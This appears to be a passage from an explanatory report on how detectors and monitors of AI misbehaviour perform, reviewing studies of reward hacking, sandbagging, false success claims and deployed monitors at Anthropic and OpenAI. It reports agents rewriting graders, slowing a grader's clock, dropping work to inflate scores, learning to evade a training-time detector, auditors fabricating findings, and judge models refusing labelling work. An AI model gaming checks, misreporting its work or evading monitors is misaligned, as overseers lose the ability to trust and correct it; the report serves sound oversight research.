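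Both detectors read only the transcript. If an agent says it has paid a refund, the operator can check the payments database instead. The agent's wording can't change the database record, so this check is closer to mass spectrometry than a second reading of the transcript would be. The study recommends such direct checks where the stakes are high. Both passes of Anthropic's detector for coding agents read the same input, so they may well share errors.

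### Requiring both flags or accepting either

A confirmatory test is one way of combining two detectors, in which an item counts as flagged only if both flag it. The operator can also run both detectors on everything and act if either flags an item. For the million-transcript case, with a second detector that catches 90% of bad transcripts and flags 1% of innocent ones, the results are:

| Rule | Bad transcripts caught, of 100 | False flags | Precision |
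|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 98 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| Second detector alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Both must flag, independent errors | 88 | 500 | 15% |
| Either may flag, independent errors | 99.8 | 59,494 | 0.2% |
| Both must flag, complete overlap | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Either may flag, complete overlap | 98 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

Complete overlap means that, for each kind of error, the detector with fewer errors makes only errors that the other also makes. Requiring both detectors to flag a case then gives the same result as using the second alone, and accepting a flag from either gives the same result as using the first alone. Requiring both flags doesn't remove false alarms that the detectors share, and accepting either flag doesn't catch cases that both miss.

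If errors are independent and the base rate is 0.01%, accepting either flag catches 11.6 more bad transcripts than requiring both, but raises about 59,000 more false alarms. That is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 5,100 times as harmful as a false alarm. At a base rate of 1%, the threshold falls to about 50 times. An operator for whom a miss is 119 times as harmful as a false alarm should therefore require both flags at a base rate of 0.01% and accept either at 1%.

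Munigety compared requiring both flags with accepting either in the imagined customer-service system described earlier, where a model drafts replies and sometimes addresses the wrong person. One monitor reads a feature of the model's internal activity, extracted with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the activity into separate components. The other is a hand-written rule that parses the sentence, with an assumed failure rate of 5%. At the paper's assumed costs and model error rate of 2%, the feature monitor alone was cheapest, at $8.96 per 1,000 queries against $1,000 with no monitor. It caught 99% of errors, and a second detector is of little use when the first is nearly perfect. Requiring both flags reduced the share caught to 94%, because the hand-written rule missed some errors that the feature monitor had found, and accepting either flag added the rule's false alarms.

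The feature monitor alone had the lowest cost for error rates from 0.5% to 10%, and accepting either flag had the lowest cost at 20%. The paper also claims that requiring both flags is best when a miss costs much more than a false alarm, and that accepting either is best when a miss costs relatively little. Its own cost formula implies the reverse, because requiring both flags can only add misses, which does more harm as the cost of a miss rises. The base-rate result fits the formula, but operators should work out the effect of the cost ratio for themselves.

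### How long a drug stays detectable

A second urine test cannot detect a substance that has already left the urine. Cocaine's metabolite stays there for two to four days, according to *Transcranial magnetic stimulation in cocaine use disorder and the risk of seizure*. A test in the first two hours or so after use may also miss the metabolite because it may not have reached the urine yet. *Case Report Highlighting Cardiovascular Effects of Concomitant Use of Methamphetamine and Marijuana* notes that methamphetamine is typically detectable for about 60 hours. For chronic cannabis users the window can exceed two weeks, and *Drug‐facilitated crime* warns that a positive result cannot establish when the person last used the drug.

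The detection window depends on the threshold as well as the substance. In *A sensitive assay for urinary cocaine metabolite benzoylecgonine shows more positive results* (2017), Nickley, Pesce and Krock lowered the cutoff for the cocaine metabolite from the usual 100 nanograms per millilitre to 5. Of 4,252 samples above the new cutoff, 2,206 (52%) would have counted as negative under the old one. The window grew to between 17 and 22 days after the last use. One patient's reading, adjusted for how dilute the urine was, fell from 12,707 to 132 in three days and then took two weeks to reach 4. The window estimate comes from very few patients, and all three researchers worked for a testing company.

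Lowering an AI detector's threshold can extend its window in the same way. The detector may flag the first weak signs of misbehaviour in time to stop it, but will raise more false alarms.

### The window for prevention and the window for evidence

The window for preventing harm opens when the first sign of misbehaviour appears in something the detector reads. The operator can prevent all of the harm only if

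time to flag + time to review + time to stop the agent < time from first sign to harm

Deleting a branch on a remote server takes about a second, so only a detector that holds the command until it has finished checking it can prevent the deletion. Copying a large database might take six hours. If reviewers reach the flag after four hours, they can stop the last third of the copying. A faster detector would barely help, because nearly all the delay comes from the flag waiting for review.

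Sampling can also make an operator miss the window. If the operator checks running agents once an hour, ten minutes of misbehaviour has a one-in-six chance of coinciding with a check, however accurate the detector is.

How long evidence remains available depends mostly on what the operator keeps. If the system deletes logs after 14 days and somebody reviews them every 30 days, the logs from the first 16 days are gone by each review. Recording only a tenth of sessions has a similar effect, since nobody can investigate the rest later.

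US rules in the Federal Register require drug laboratories to keep positive samples frozen for at least a year and the supporting records for at least two, so a second laboratory can repeat the test. *Increasing prevalence of illicit drug use among employees at Swedish workplaces* describes how, in Sweden, the laboratory sends a stored second sample elsewhere for analysis if an employee challenges a result. The US rule on keeping samples does not cover negatives, so laboratories may have discarded the missed cases by the time a better test is available. An operator who keeps only flagged transcripts has the same problem. Keeping at least a random sample of the unflagged ones would let the operator check them for misses with a later detector.

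Records are useful only if nobody has altered them. The US rules require everyone who handles a sample to sign for it, and laboratories also test the urine itself for tampering. Real urine contains creatinine, a waste product from muscle, so a sample with almost none and an abnormal density counts as "substituted". An agent that can write to its own logs could similarly remove evidence. The operator can store the logs where the agent's credentials don't work and check them for gaps. The operator should not count a session with a gap as clean, although a gap would not prove misbehaviour.

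A late finding may also be hard to date. If a reviewer finds a leaked password in a code repository after the relevant logs have expired, the reviewer can't tell from the password which session put it there, just as a lab can't tell from a positive cannabis test when somebody smoked.

### Looking more than once

An operator with time left in the detection window can check a transcript again. Suppose one check catches 20% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. If ten checks are independent, the chance that all ten miss a bad transcript is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, so they catch 89%. But the chance that at least one check flags an innocent transcript also rises, from 1% to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%.

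Ten looks at each of the million transcripts find 89 of the 100 bad ones and raise about 95,600 false flags. Precision is 0.09%, less than half the 0.2% of a single look. The operator can raise precision to 1.4% by acting only when at least two of the ten looks flag a transcript. This rule catches 62 of the bad transcripts, with about 4,300 false flags.

These figures assume that each look has an independent chance of success, which is rarely true of ten looks at the same transcript. Suppose half the bad transcripts contain a visible sign of misbehaviour, which each look has a 40% chance of noticing, and the other half contain none. One look still catches 20% of the bad transcripts overall. Ten looks catch about 50%, and so do a hundred, because the other half contain nothing to notice. Changing the judge's prompt for each look may not help much either, since the overlap in *Nine Judges,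 Two Effective Votes* persisted across prompts.

Checks of separate sessions are usually more independent than repeated checks of the same session, because an agent that hides its tracks in one session may leave them in another. Checking different kinds of evidence helps for the same reason. For example, an operator might read the transcript once, run a probe on the model's internal activity, and compare the agent's claims with the files it changed.

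One event can also produce several flags. Nickley and colleagues advise repeating the test a week after a weak cocaine positive and checking whether the level has fallen, because a second positive may come from the same use. Likewise, if an agent writes a forbidden command into a file and later sessions load that file, a detector may flag each of those sessions. An operator who counted these flags as separate incidents would overestimate how often the agent misbehaves.

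### Detectors that read text as it is generated

A detector that waits for a complete answer may flag harmful text only after the user has seen it. Streaming detectors check each token, a word or piece of a word, as the model produces it. *Kelp* (2025) describes detectors that run alongside the model and reuse its internal activity, which adds little computing time.

Checking every token is an extreme case of repeated looking. If a detector wrongly flags one innocent token in 10,000 and its errors are independent, it will flag 4.9% of innocent 500-token answers. The method in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) reduces this problem by stopping the answer only after the detector has flagged k tokens, a number the operator chooses. In the paper's illustration, the detector flags "look" and then "filthy", and the answer stops at "filthy". Raising k reduces false alarms but causes more misses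 and lets more harmful text through before the answer stops. With k = 2 and independent errors, the share of innocent answers stopped would fall from 4.9% to 0.12%. The real improvement is probably smaller, because neighbouring tokens share a context, so an innocent passage that triggers one flag may trigger several.

A streaming detector's delay includes both the wait for enough text to justify a flag and the time needed to compute the verdict. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* measured computing times of 1.19 milliseconds for its classifier and about 4 seconds for an LLM judge. Both read finished transcripts, so these times exclude any wait for evidence. If a model writes 50 tokens a second and the operator doesn't hold the text back, about 200 tokens appear while the judge is working, but the classifier would finish before the next token appeared.

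Checking in chunks adds a further delay. If the detector runs after every 100 tokens and a harmful passage can begin anywhere, another 50 tokens appear on average before the next check. The operator can protect the user by holding each chunk until the verdict arrives, but with the four-second judge this adds four seconds per chunk. An agent's tool calls are easier to hold because they cause harm only when they run. Even so, sending 100 calls to that judge one after another adds almost seven minutes to a task.

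Measuring how much harmful text appears before a detector flags it requires labels that few test sets are likely to have. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ADTGuard* that a label for a whole answer does not show where the harmful part begins. A test with such labels can show that a detector caught a harmful answer, but not whether it did so at the first harmful word or the last. Their own detector combines evidence from several layers of the network and accumulates it over successive tokens. They report strong detection and "competitive per-token latency", but this latency is the computing time for each token and does not include how much harmful text came before the flag. To measure that, a developer has to mark where the harm starts in each test answer and count the tokens from there to the flag. The count is meaningful only alongside the false-positive rate, because a detector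 that flags every answer at its first word has no delay but also flags every harmless answer.

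## Tests of detectors on labelled transcripts

Most of the calculations above used assumed error rates. Rates measured on labelled transcripts depend on the detector, but also on where the transcripts came from, how the researchers labelled them and where they set the threshold.

### Reward hacking and sandbagging

METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI models, had begun using LLM judges to look for cheating in its own tests, but had no labelled transcripts to check the judges against. It therefore built MALT (METR, 2025), a set of 10,919 transcripts in which 21 models worked on software and research tasks. METR was mainly concerned with reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by exploiting how it is graded without doing what was asked, and sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test.

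Contractors and METR staff reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts by hand. They labelled 1,014 as innocent and found behaviour of interest in the other 1,676. METR presumes that the remaining 8,229 transcripts are innocent but estimates that about 6% of those labels are wrong. A perfect detector would flag about 490 of these transcripts and appear to have a false-positive rate of 6%. METR tested its judges only on the reviewed transcripts.

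The reward hacking was mostly spontaneous. METR found 103 cases by looking for abnormal scores, searching for words such as "exploit" and having models sort the transcripts. It found hardly any spontaneous sandbagging, and none of the most severe kinds, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform without getting caught. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, which would have made the sandbagging obvious to a detector, so METR had a second model edit the reasoning. For example, "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task".

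Each judge read a transcript in chunks, with the first five messages repeated in every chunk for context, and gave a score from 0 to 10 with a reason. METR estimated that its staff could handle a false-positive rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, the best judges caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. The estimates are rough because there were so few cases of reward hacking. The AUROC for one judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, could be anywhere from 0.79 to 0.89.

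Some of the misses were obvious to a human. In one transcript, an agent asked to make a program run faster instead slowed the grader's clock to a thousandth of its real speed, and described this in a code comment. The o4-mini judge gave the transcript a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers. The judges also rarely gave scores between 0 and 10, which leaves an operator few thresholds to choose from.

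Hall and Thompson reran the test a year later with METR's prompt. They used two of the original judges, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also tried Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both refused to label the transcripts. At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest judges caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Every judge caught OpenAI's o3 cheating on a task to write a system for solving programming problems. The model found that it shared a software library with the grader, and it rewrote the scoring function to pass every submission.

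The newer judges were therefore better at finding reward hacking but hardly better at finding sandbagging. One likely reason is that some sandbagging leaves no sign in the transcript. Cheating on a coding task has to appear in the code, and METR's judges caught about as much of it when they couldn't see the agent's reasoning, but they were worse at catching sandbagging. An agent that sandbags skilfully may look exactly like a weaker model, and METR thinks that detecting this might require comparing the model's results across many tasks. If so, no judge that reads one transcript at a time will catch it, however capable.

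Hall and Thompson found that the harder they tried to catch every case, the more false alarms they had to sort through. They therefore prefer to use AI auditors to estimate how common misbehaviour is, which doesn't require knowing which flags are right. Suppose 100 of 1,000 transcripts contain sandbagging, and a judge catches 80% of them with a 5% false-positive rate. The judge correctly flags 80 transcripts, wrongly flags 45 and misses 20. It has flagged 12.5% of the transcripts, but the Rogan-Gladen correction described earlier recovers the true rate of 10%.

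As before, this works only if the judge's error rates carry over to the operator's transcripts and misbehaviour isn't very rare. An operator can't use MALT to estimate how rare misbehaviour is, because METR searched for bad transcripts and produced many of them itself.

### Cheating or honest failure

For its main results, METR compared transcripts of misbehaviour with entirely innocent ones. Telling a cheat from an honest agent that made mistakes is harder, and honest mistakes are likely to be far more common in real use. Kezendirane (2026) built a test for this distinction in *Hacking or Just Failing?*. An agent has to match four orders with their delivery records and submit a report. It sees a score equal to the share of orders in its report that it has marked complete. It can cheat by dropping unfinished orders from the report or by marking them complete without doing the work. An honest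 agent that records the wrong quantities can get the same inflated score.

A program labels each run by replaying it, undoing any suspected cheating and recalculating the score. In one example with six orders, an agent finished three and dropped the other three from its report, for a score of 100%. Putting the dropped orders back lowers the score to 50%, which shows that dropping them inflated the score. An agent that tried all six but got some wrong keeps its 100%, because there is no cheating to undo. These labels don't depend on anyone's judgement of a transcript, but they can't distinguish a deliberate cheat from a confused agent.

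The main test used 60 runs by a small agent, Llama 3.1 8B. They included 14 attempts to cheat, 35 honest failures and 9 honest successes; Kezendirane excluded the other two. All detectors used a threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Detector | Attempts caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt listing two forbidden actions | 13 | 20 | 0.70 |
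| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt defining cheating by its effect on the score | 4 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, same prompt about effects | 9 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 | 1 | 0.98 |

The AUROC here compares the attempts to cheat only with the 29 honest failures that had inflated scores.

Changing the small judge's prompt mostly reduced either misses or false alarms while increasing the other. *AutoMonitor-Bench* found a similar trade-off when it tested 22 models on 3,010 labelled samples. A more capable judge separated cheats from honest failures better, but there were only 14 attempts to cheat, so the 95% interval for Gemini's AUROC is wide, from 0.66 to 0.93. The rules did best because they check for the same two actions as the labelling program.

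A third way to cheat, which neither the rules nor the prompts mentioned, is to add extra orders to the report and complete them to raise the score. Kezendirane wrote five runs that did this and had Gemini read each one four times, with different prompts and evidence. Gemini described the extra work accurately in 16 of the 20 readings but never flagged it, and it also flagged none of 25 further runs. A reviewer who saw only Gemini's scores would have had no reason to look at these runs, although its written explanations might have raised questions.

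The small judge flagged all 25 of the further runs and none of 25 honest runs that looked similar, but its explanations described things that had not happened. On the first five runs, for example, it claimed that the agent had removed required orders, when the agent had actually added extra ones. A reviewer who checks only the explanation may therefore wrongly dismiss a correct flag. When Kezendirane gave the judge a structured list of changes as additional evidence, it also flagged 15 of the 25 honest runs.

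### False claims of success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, which studies agents that falsely claim to have finished a task, also had to separate these false claims from honest failures. Its main data were 9,876 customer-service runs by eight families of models. The benchmark compares the final state of a database with the correct one, and 1,730 runs failed this check. The study then searched each failed agent's last message for phrases that claim success, such as "successfully", or admit failure, such as "unable". This sorted the failed runs into 616 false claims of success, 753 honest failures and 361 unclear cases.

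Human reviewers checked 200 of these labels and agreed with 91.5%. A classifier trained without the last message had an AUROC of 0.924, almost as high as the 0.934 for one trained on the last message alone. This suggests that the classifiers did not score well simply by learning the phrases used for labelling.

For deployment, the study ranked runs by a classifier's score and flagged the highest:

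| Share of runs flagged | False claims caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% |

When an operator goes from flagging 10% of transcripts to 20%, only about one in eight of the added flags is correct. This shows why average precision is a poor guide to setting a threshold.

The precision figures also depend on a base rate of about 7%, the share of false claims among false claims and genuine successes combined. If the base rate were 1% and the error rates stayed the same, flags that are right half the time in the table would be right about 12% of the time.

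Precision can mislead when detectors are tested on sets with different shares of false claims. When each flagged 10% of its test set, the best LLM judge had a precision of 58% and the classifier 50%, but nearly half of the judge's test set was false claims. If false claims had made up only 7% of that set, the judge's precision would have been about 11%. The judge also caught only 13% of the false claims, compared with 72% for the classifier. Combining the two helped only slightly. The study concludes that neither is precise enough to act on without human review.

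### Labels that miss misbehaviour

A detector can also look wrong because the label is wrong. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) released 173,561 runs in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, tried to solve programming problems in up to three turns. In some runs but not others, the model could edit the file of tests that checked its work. A run counted as bad if the model took a shortcut, such as weakening a test or printing the expected answers without computing them.

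An LLM judge labelled most of the runs. At first the researchers sent it only runs that had passed the tests or changed the test file, and skipped those with very short solutions. They later checked 1,000 of the skipped runs in which the agent could edit the tests and found 104 shortcuts. In nearly all of these, the agent had gutted the test file and written no solution, so the length filter had skipped them.

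Labelling the skipped runs properly added 8,413 shortcuts, about a quarter of the final total. Under the first set of labels, correctly flagging these shortcuts would have raised a detector's false-positive rate. A human annotator later checked 305 of the final labels without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with 97% of them. Most of the nine disagreements were about whether particular edits to the test file counted as shortcuts.

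Researchers also have to decide whether a failed attempt counts as misbehaviour. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors on two sets of labels, one that marked every attempted shortcut as bad and one that marked only successful shortcuts. On runs with editable tests, the detectors trained on all attempts ranked attempted shortcuts above honest work almost perfectly, with AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.998. Those trained only on successes scored between 0.13 and 0.65 on the same task. A score below 0.5 means the detector usually rated attempted shortcuts as less suspicious than honest work.

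For oversight, it makes more sense to count attempts. An agent that tries to cheat and fails may succeed next time. METR labelled attempts in MALT partly because models may try to sandbag and fail before they can do it competently.

### Results in different settings

The main detector in Jiang and colleagues combines the model's internal activity with features of the files it wrote. They compared it with a version that reads only internal activity and with Qwen3-8B acting as an LLM judge. The share of shortcuts caught at a 1% false-positive rate varied greatly with the setting:

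| Detector | All test runs | Agent can edit the tests | Agent cannot edit the tests, runs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal activity and file features | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Internal activity only | 92% | 71% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B as an LLM judge | 68% | 6% | 99% |

The judge caught nearly every solution that printed or looked up the expected answers, but almost none of the edited tests. An operator who relied on its overall catch rate of 68% would misjudge how well it detects either kind.

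A stricter threshold makes the differences larger. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which is closer to what an operator needs when misbehaviour is rare, the combined detector caught 92% of all shortcuts but only 74% of those in runs with editable tests. The version that reads only internal activity caught 41% of them.

The original prompts encouraged cheating by telling the agent to pass the tests "by any means necessary". The prompt for read-only tests also said that printing the expected answers was acceptable. Removing both statements reduced shortcuts on read-only tests from 22% of runs to 0.9% (37 of 4,000). When the agent could edit the tests, removing "by any means necessary" did not reduce shortcuts, which occurred in 16.3% of runs before the change and 19.5% after. Tests that use such prompts may therefore greatly exaggerate how often agents cheat in one setting but not in another.

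The researchers applied their old thresholds to these new runs. A threshold that had given the activity-only detector a 1% false-positive rate now gave 0.1% on read-only tests and 3.0% on editable ones. An operator relying on the original test could get a tenth or three times as many false alarms as expected. The detector still caught 73% of the shortcuts on read-only tests (based on only 37 cases) and 82% on editable ones.

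The same threshold can also produce very different false-positive rates in different models. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) collected eleven public datasets on reward hacking and tested six language models as judges on 5,021 transcripts from six of the datasets. They kept each dataset's own labels and used the same prompt throughout. Each judge gave a probability from 0 to 100, and any score above 50 counted as a flag. The false-positive rate was 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano, which tended to give innocent transcripts high scores. An operator who replaces one judge with another therefore has to set the threshold again.

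Results also varied between datasets. The four strongest judges that read all six were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE, where agents use tools over many steps, than on the other four. The share of bad transcripts they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. The cause is unclear because, as Quan and colleagues point out, these two datasets differ from the others in several ways, including the tasks, the length of the transcripts and how the misbehaviour arose.

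They also left out transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens, which may have made the test easier. Kezendirane cites a 2026 study by Martin and Roger in which leading models missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often when the actions came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity.

No single transcript format is best for every judge. When Quan and colleagues removed the reasoning text, the AUROC of a small judge, Qwen3.5-4B, rose from 0.779 to 0.849, but that of the stronger Qwen Flash fell from 0.977 to 0.950. An operator should test the judge with the same model, prompt and transcript format it will use in deployment.

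Pooling data from several sources can make a detector look better than it is. If one source contains obvious cheating and another contains obviously innocent work, a detector can get a high AUROC even if it can't tell cheating from innocent work within either source. In the test by Jiang and colleagues, the Qwen3-8B judge scored 0.92 when they pooled all the runs but 0.79 when they compared only runs on the same programming problem. An operator who monitors one kind of task should rely on the second figure.

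Detectors trained on examples have a similar problem with unfamiliar data. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* measured one classifier on four kinds of test set:

| What was new in the test set | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the runs themselves | 0.94 |
| The family of models | 0.91 |
| The tasks | 0.83 |
| The business (airline or retail) | 0.67 |

A developer who splits a dataset at random gets the first result, while a company that installs the detector in a new line of business may get a result closer to the last. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new business, a simpler version of the classifier recovered most of the loss, improving from about 0.70 to between 0.79 and 0.83.

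### Training an agent against a detector

An agent can also change its behaviour in response to the detector. Jiang and colleagues trained their coding agent with reinforcement learning, in which a model repeats a task and learns from rewards. They rewarded it for passing the tests and subtracted a penalty based on a word-frequency detector's score.

The agent learned to cheat in a way the detector missed, largely by leaving comments out of its code. On runs that passed the tests, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.14, and it scored 339 of 344 shortcuts below 0.5. Shortcuts again made up 46% of passing runs. A detector that read internal activity and was not used in the training still flagged 96% of the shortcuts.

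This resembles the concealment in Gans and Holden's economic model, although the agent learned it through training and did not need to know about the detector. A developer can notice the problem by keeping one detector out of training.

With a strong penalty based on internal activity, by contrast, only 1% to 5% of passing runs were shortcuts, and the detector remained accurate. With a weak penalty, the agent still gained from cheating and kept doing it. The researchers did not test an agent that deliberately tried to fool the detector.

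### Innocent models that look guilty

Some methods of investigation produce false alarms because innocent models react to them in the same way as guilty ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found this in an exercise described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, and another had to work out which were sandbagging. Two were sandbagging, performing badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were innocent, but the first team had given some of the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators.

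The investigators first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes of internal activity. They flagged all three innocent models and missed one of the two sandbaggers. The odd habits made innocent transcripts look suspicious and also set off the probes. A probe correctly pointed to one sandbagger, but the investigators struggled to decide whether to trust it when other evidence conflicted with it.

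The investigators then received up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models. If a model has been hiding an ability, a little training on correct answers may bring it out. Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of both sandbaggers and helped the investigators identify the one they had missed. But it sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging. A model can underperform for harmless reasons that training also fixes, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove sandbagging. The investigators still classified three of the five models wrongly.

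Taylor and colleagues could not estimate error rates because the final game had only five models. The first team was also trying to cause mistakes, and it trained the sandbagging directly into the models. Accidental sandbagging might be easier to notice, particularly if the model writes about it in its reasoning, but it might also be harder to remove by training.

The researchers recommend that developers use this kind of training before they measure a model's abilities, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. This avoids the problem of false positives. The measurement is meant to show what the model can do, so training a model that was not sandbagging takes some extra effort but involves no false accusation.

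A detector's training can also cause false alarms. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models and look for hidden behaviour. They first rewarded the auditor for more concerning findings. They also tried a simple reward for investigations of models whose instructions contained a planted behaviour. In both cases the auditor learned to exploit the reward, either by manufacturing alarming findings or by reporting conclusions it had not established. Some versions pressed the other model until it confessed.

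In their next version, a judge compared two investigations of the same model and rewarded the better one. This was harder to exploit, but Rosu and Wang found that they also had to include models without hidden behaviours to keep false positives low. If every model in training has a hidden behaviour, an auditor loses nothing by always claiming to have found one.

In their best version, half of each training batch taught the auditor when not to raise an alarm. This auditor scored 99.6 on their measure of avoiding false positives and 72.7 on audit quality, where the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.0. It also learned to run controlled experiments, changing one scenario at a time to see how the other model responded, and stopped pushing for confessions. The innocent models in its training only lacked a planted behaviour, so the Institute's innocent models, which have odd habits designed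 to look suspicious, would be a harder test of whether it can avoid false alarms.

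## What deployed detectors report

Companies rarely have labels for live traffic, so for deployed detectors they mostly publish figures such as the share of queries refused or the number of alerts or banned accounts. These figures include both correct and false flags and leave out whatever the detector missed.

### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the newer version of Anthropic's classifiers for weapons-related requests. Unlike the original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it works in two stages, and most exchanges go through only the first.

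The first stage is an activation probe. As Claude processes each token, the probe multiplies the numbers that the network has computed by learned weights and adds up the results. The best version in the researchers' tests used numbers from every layer of the network.

A single odd token in a harmless answer can score high, so the probe averages its scores over recent tokens. A positive score means that harm is more likely than not. If 15 tokens score −2 and one scores 8, the average is about −1.4, still below zero.

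The training labels also cover whole exchanges, although a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. The training method therefore gives the most weight to the tokens with the highest scores. It doesn't penalize the probe for giving a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful exchange, but it heavily penalizes a confident alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange.

If the averaged score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to the second stage, a classifier that Anthropic trained from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. This classifier reads the answer together with the prompt. The system then combines the two scores:

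final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The second stage can therefore override the first. If the threshold for refusal were 0, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −4 would combine to −0.7, and the answer would continue. A probe score of 6 with the same classifier score would combine to 1.5, and the system would refuse. If the system refused only when both detectors flagged an item, the classifier would have prevented that refusal.

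Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. They used a shadow deployment, which normally means that a detector scores live traffic without acting on it. The probe flagged about 5.5% of the traffic for further checking, and the full system marked 0.05% of queries for refusal. If the system had refused everything the probe flagged, it would have refused about 110 times as many queries.

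The two stages seem to share fewer errors than two language models would. On about 7,000 exchanges from testers who were trying to get harmful answers, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Nearly all of these exchanges were attempts at misuse, so the result mainly concerns shared misses and doesn't show whether both stages raise false alarms on the same innocent queries. On its own, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

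### How much the refusal rate fell

Anthropic calls the 0.05% an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues also rebuilt the earlier design themselves and measured it on production traffic, which gives a smaller improvement:

| System | Computing cost (rebuilt earlier design = 100) | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt earlier design | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
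| Two stages, both language models | 28 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system's refusal rate was about a third lower than the rebuilt version's. The final system refuses more queries than the two intermediate ones, but it costs far less to run and did better against testers who tried to break it. The comparison is approximate because the systems guarded different Claude models and so probably received different traffic.

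The 0.38% and the 0.05% may also measure slightly different things. Anthropic describes the 0.38% as an increase in refusals, which would leave out queries that the model refused anyway. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the detector flagged.

### When a refusal rate can stand in for a false-positive rate

Anthropic's announcement calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper reports it as the share of production traffic refused. Some of the refused queries presumably asked for help with weapons, and refusing them was correct.

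The difference matters only if harmful queries make up a fair share of the refusals. For a refusal rate of 0.05% and a detector that catches 90% of harmful queries, the false-positive rate depends on the base rate as follows:

| Base rate of harmful queries | False-positive rate | Share of refusals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.049% | 98% |
| 0.01% | 0.041% | 82% |
| 0.04% | 0.014% | 28% |

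The refusal rate is close to the false-positive rate in the first row but more than three times as high in the last. When harmful queries are rare, the false-positive rate can't be noticeably higher than the refusal rate, so Anthropic can treat 0.05% as an upper limit. A small sample would give a better estimate. If reviewers read 200 random refusals and found that 180 of the refused queries were harmless, the false-positive rate would be about 0.045%.

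Even when the average false-positive rate is low, some users can face frequent refusals. Suppose 1% of queries come from biologists, and all the false positives are among those queries. With an overall false-positive rate of 0.05%, the system would refuse 5% of the biologists' queries.

A low refusal rate also doesn't show how many harmful queries a detector misses, because a detector that never flagged anything would have a refusal rate of zero. Anthropic assessed misses separately by paying people to try to defeat the system. This measures how hard the system is to defeat, but not what share of the harmful queries in ordinary traffic it catches.

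### OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents

OpenAI monitors the coding agents that its own staff use. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor is an LLM judge built on GPT-5.4 Thinking. It reads the whole session, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and their results, and looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's security rules. It gives each suspicious session a category and a severity level and alerts staff, who investigate.

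The review comes within 30 minutes of the end of a session, which is quick for an investigation but too late to prevent anything the agent did. OpenAI has said a faster monitor could eventually check actions before they take effect.

Over five months, OpenAI's monitor scanned tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were testing the monitor. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming. The figures were published in March 2026, four months before agents in one of OpenAI's evaluations attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

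If the monitor read 20 million sessions, it raised a moderate alert in about one in 20,000. Even if every one of those alerts was wrong, the false-positive rate for moderate alerts would be about 0.005%. The number of alerts doesn't show how common misbehaviour is, because it includes alerts from OpenAI's own tests and leaves out misbehaviour the monitor missed.

By the rule of three, the absence of top-level alerts in 20 million sessions means that the true rate of such alerts is probably below 3 in 20 million. If the monitor catches only a tenth of serious cases, up to 30 could have occurred in those sessions. If it catches none, the absence of alerts sets no limit on the number of serious cases.

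The share of misbehaviour a monitor catches also depends on how much traffic it covers. A monitor that catches 80% of the misbehaviour in the sessions it checks, but checks only three quarters of sessions, catches 60% overall if misbehaviour is equally common in the rest. In March, OpenAI put the share of traffic outside its monitoring at less than 0.1%, mainly from custom or local set-ups. An outside review published in October 2026 found several weaknesses in the system, and OpenAI says it has fixed them. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports METR's estimate that only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from the stronger models was eligible for monitoring.

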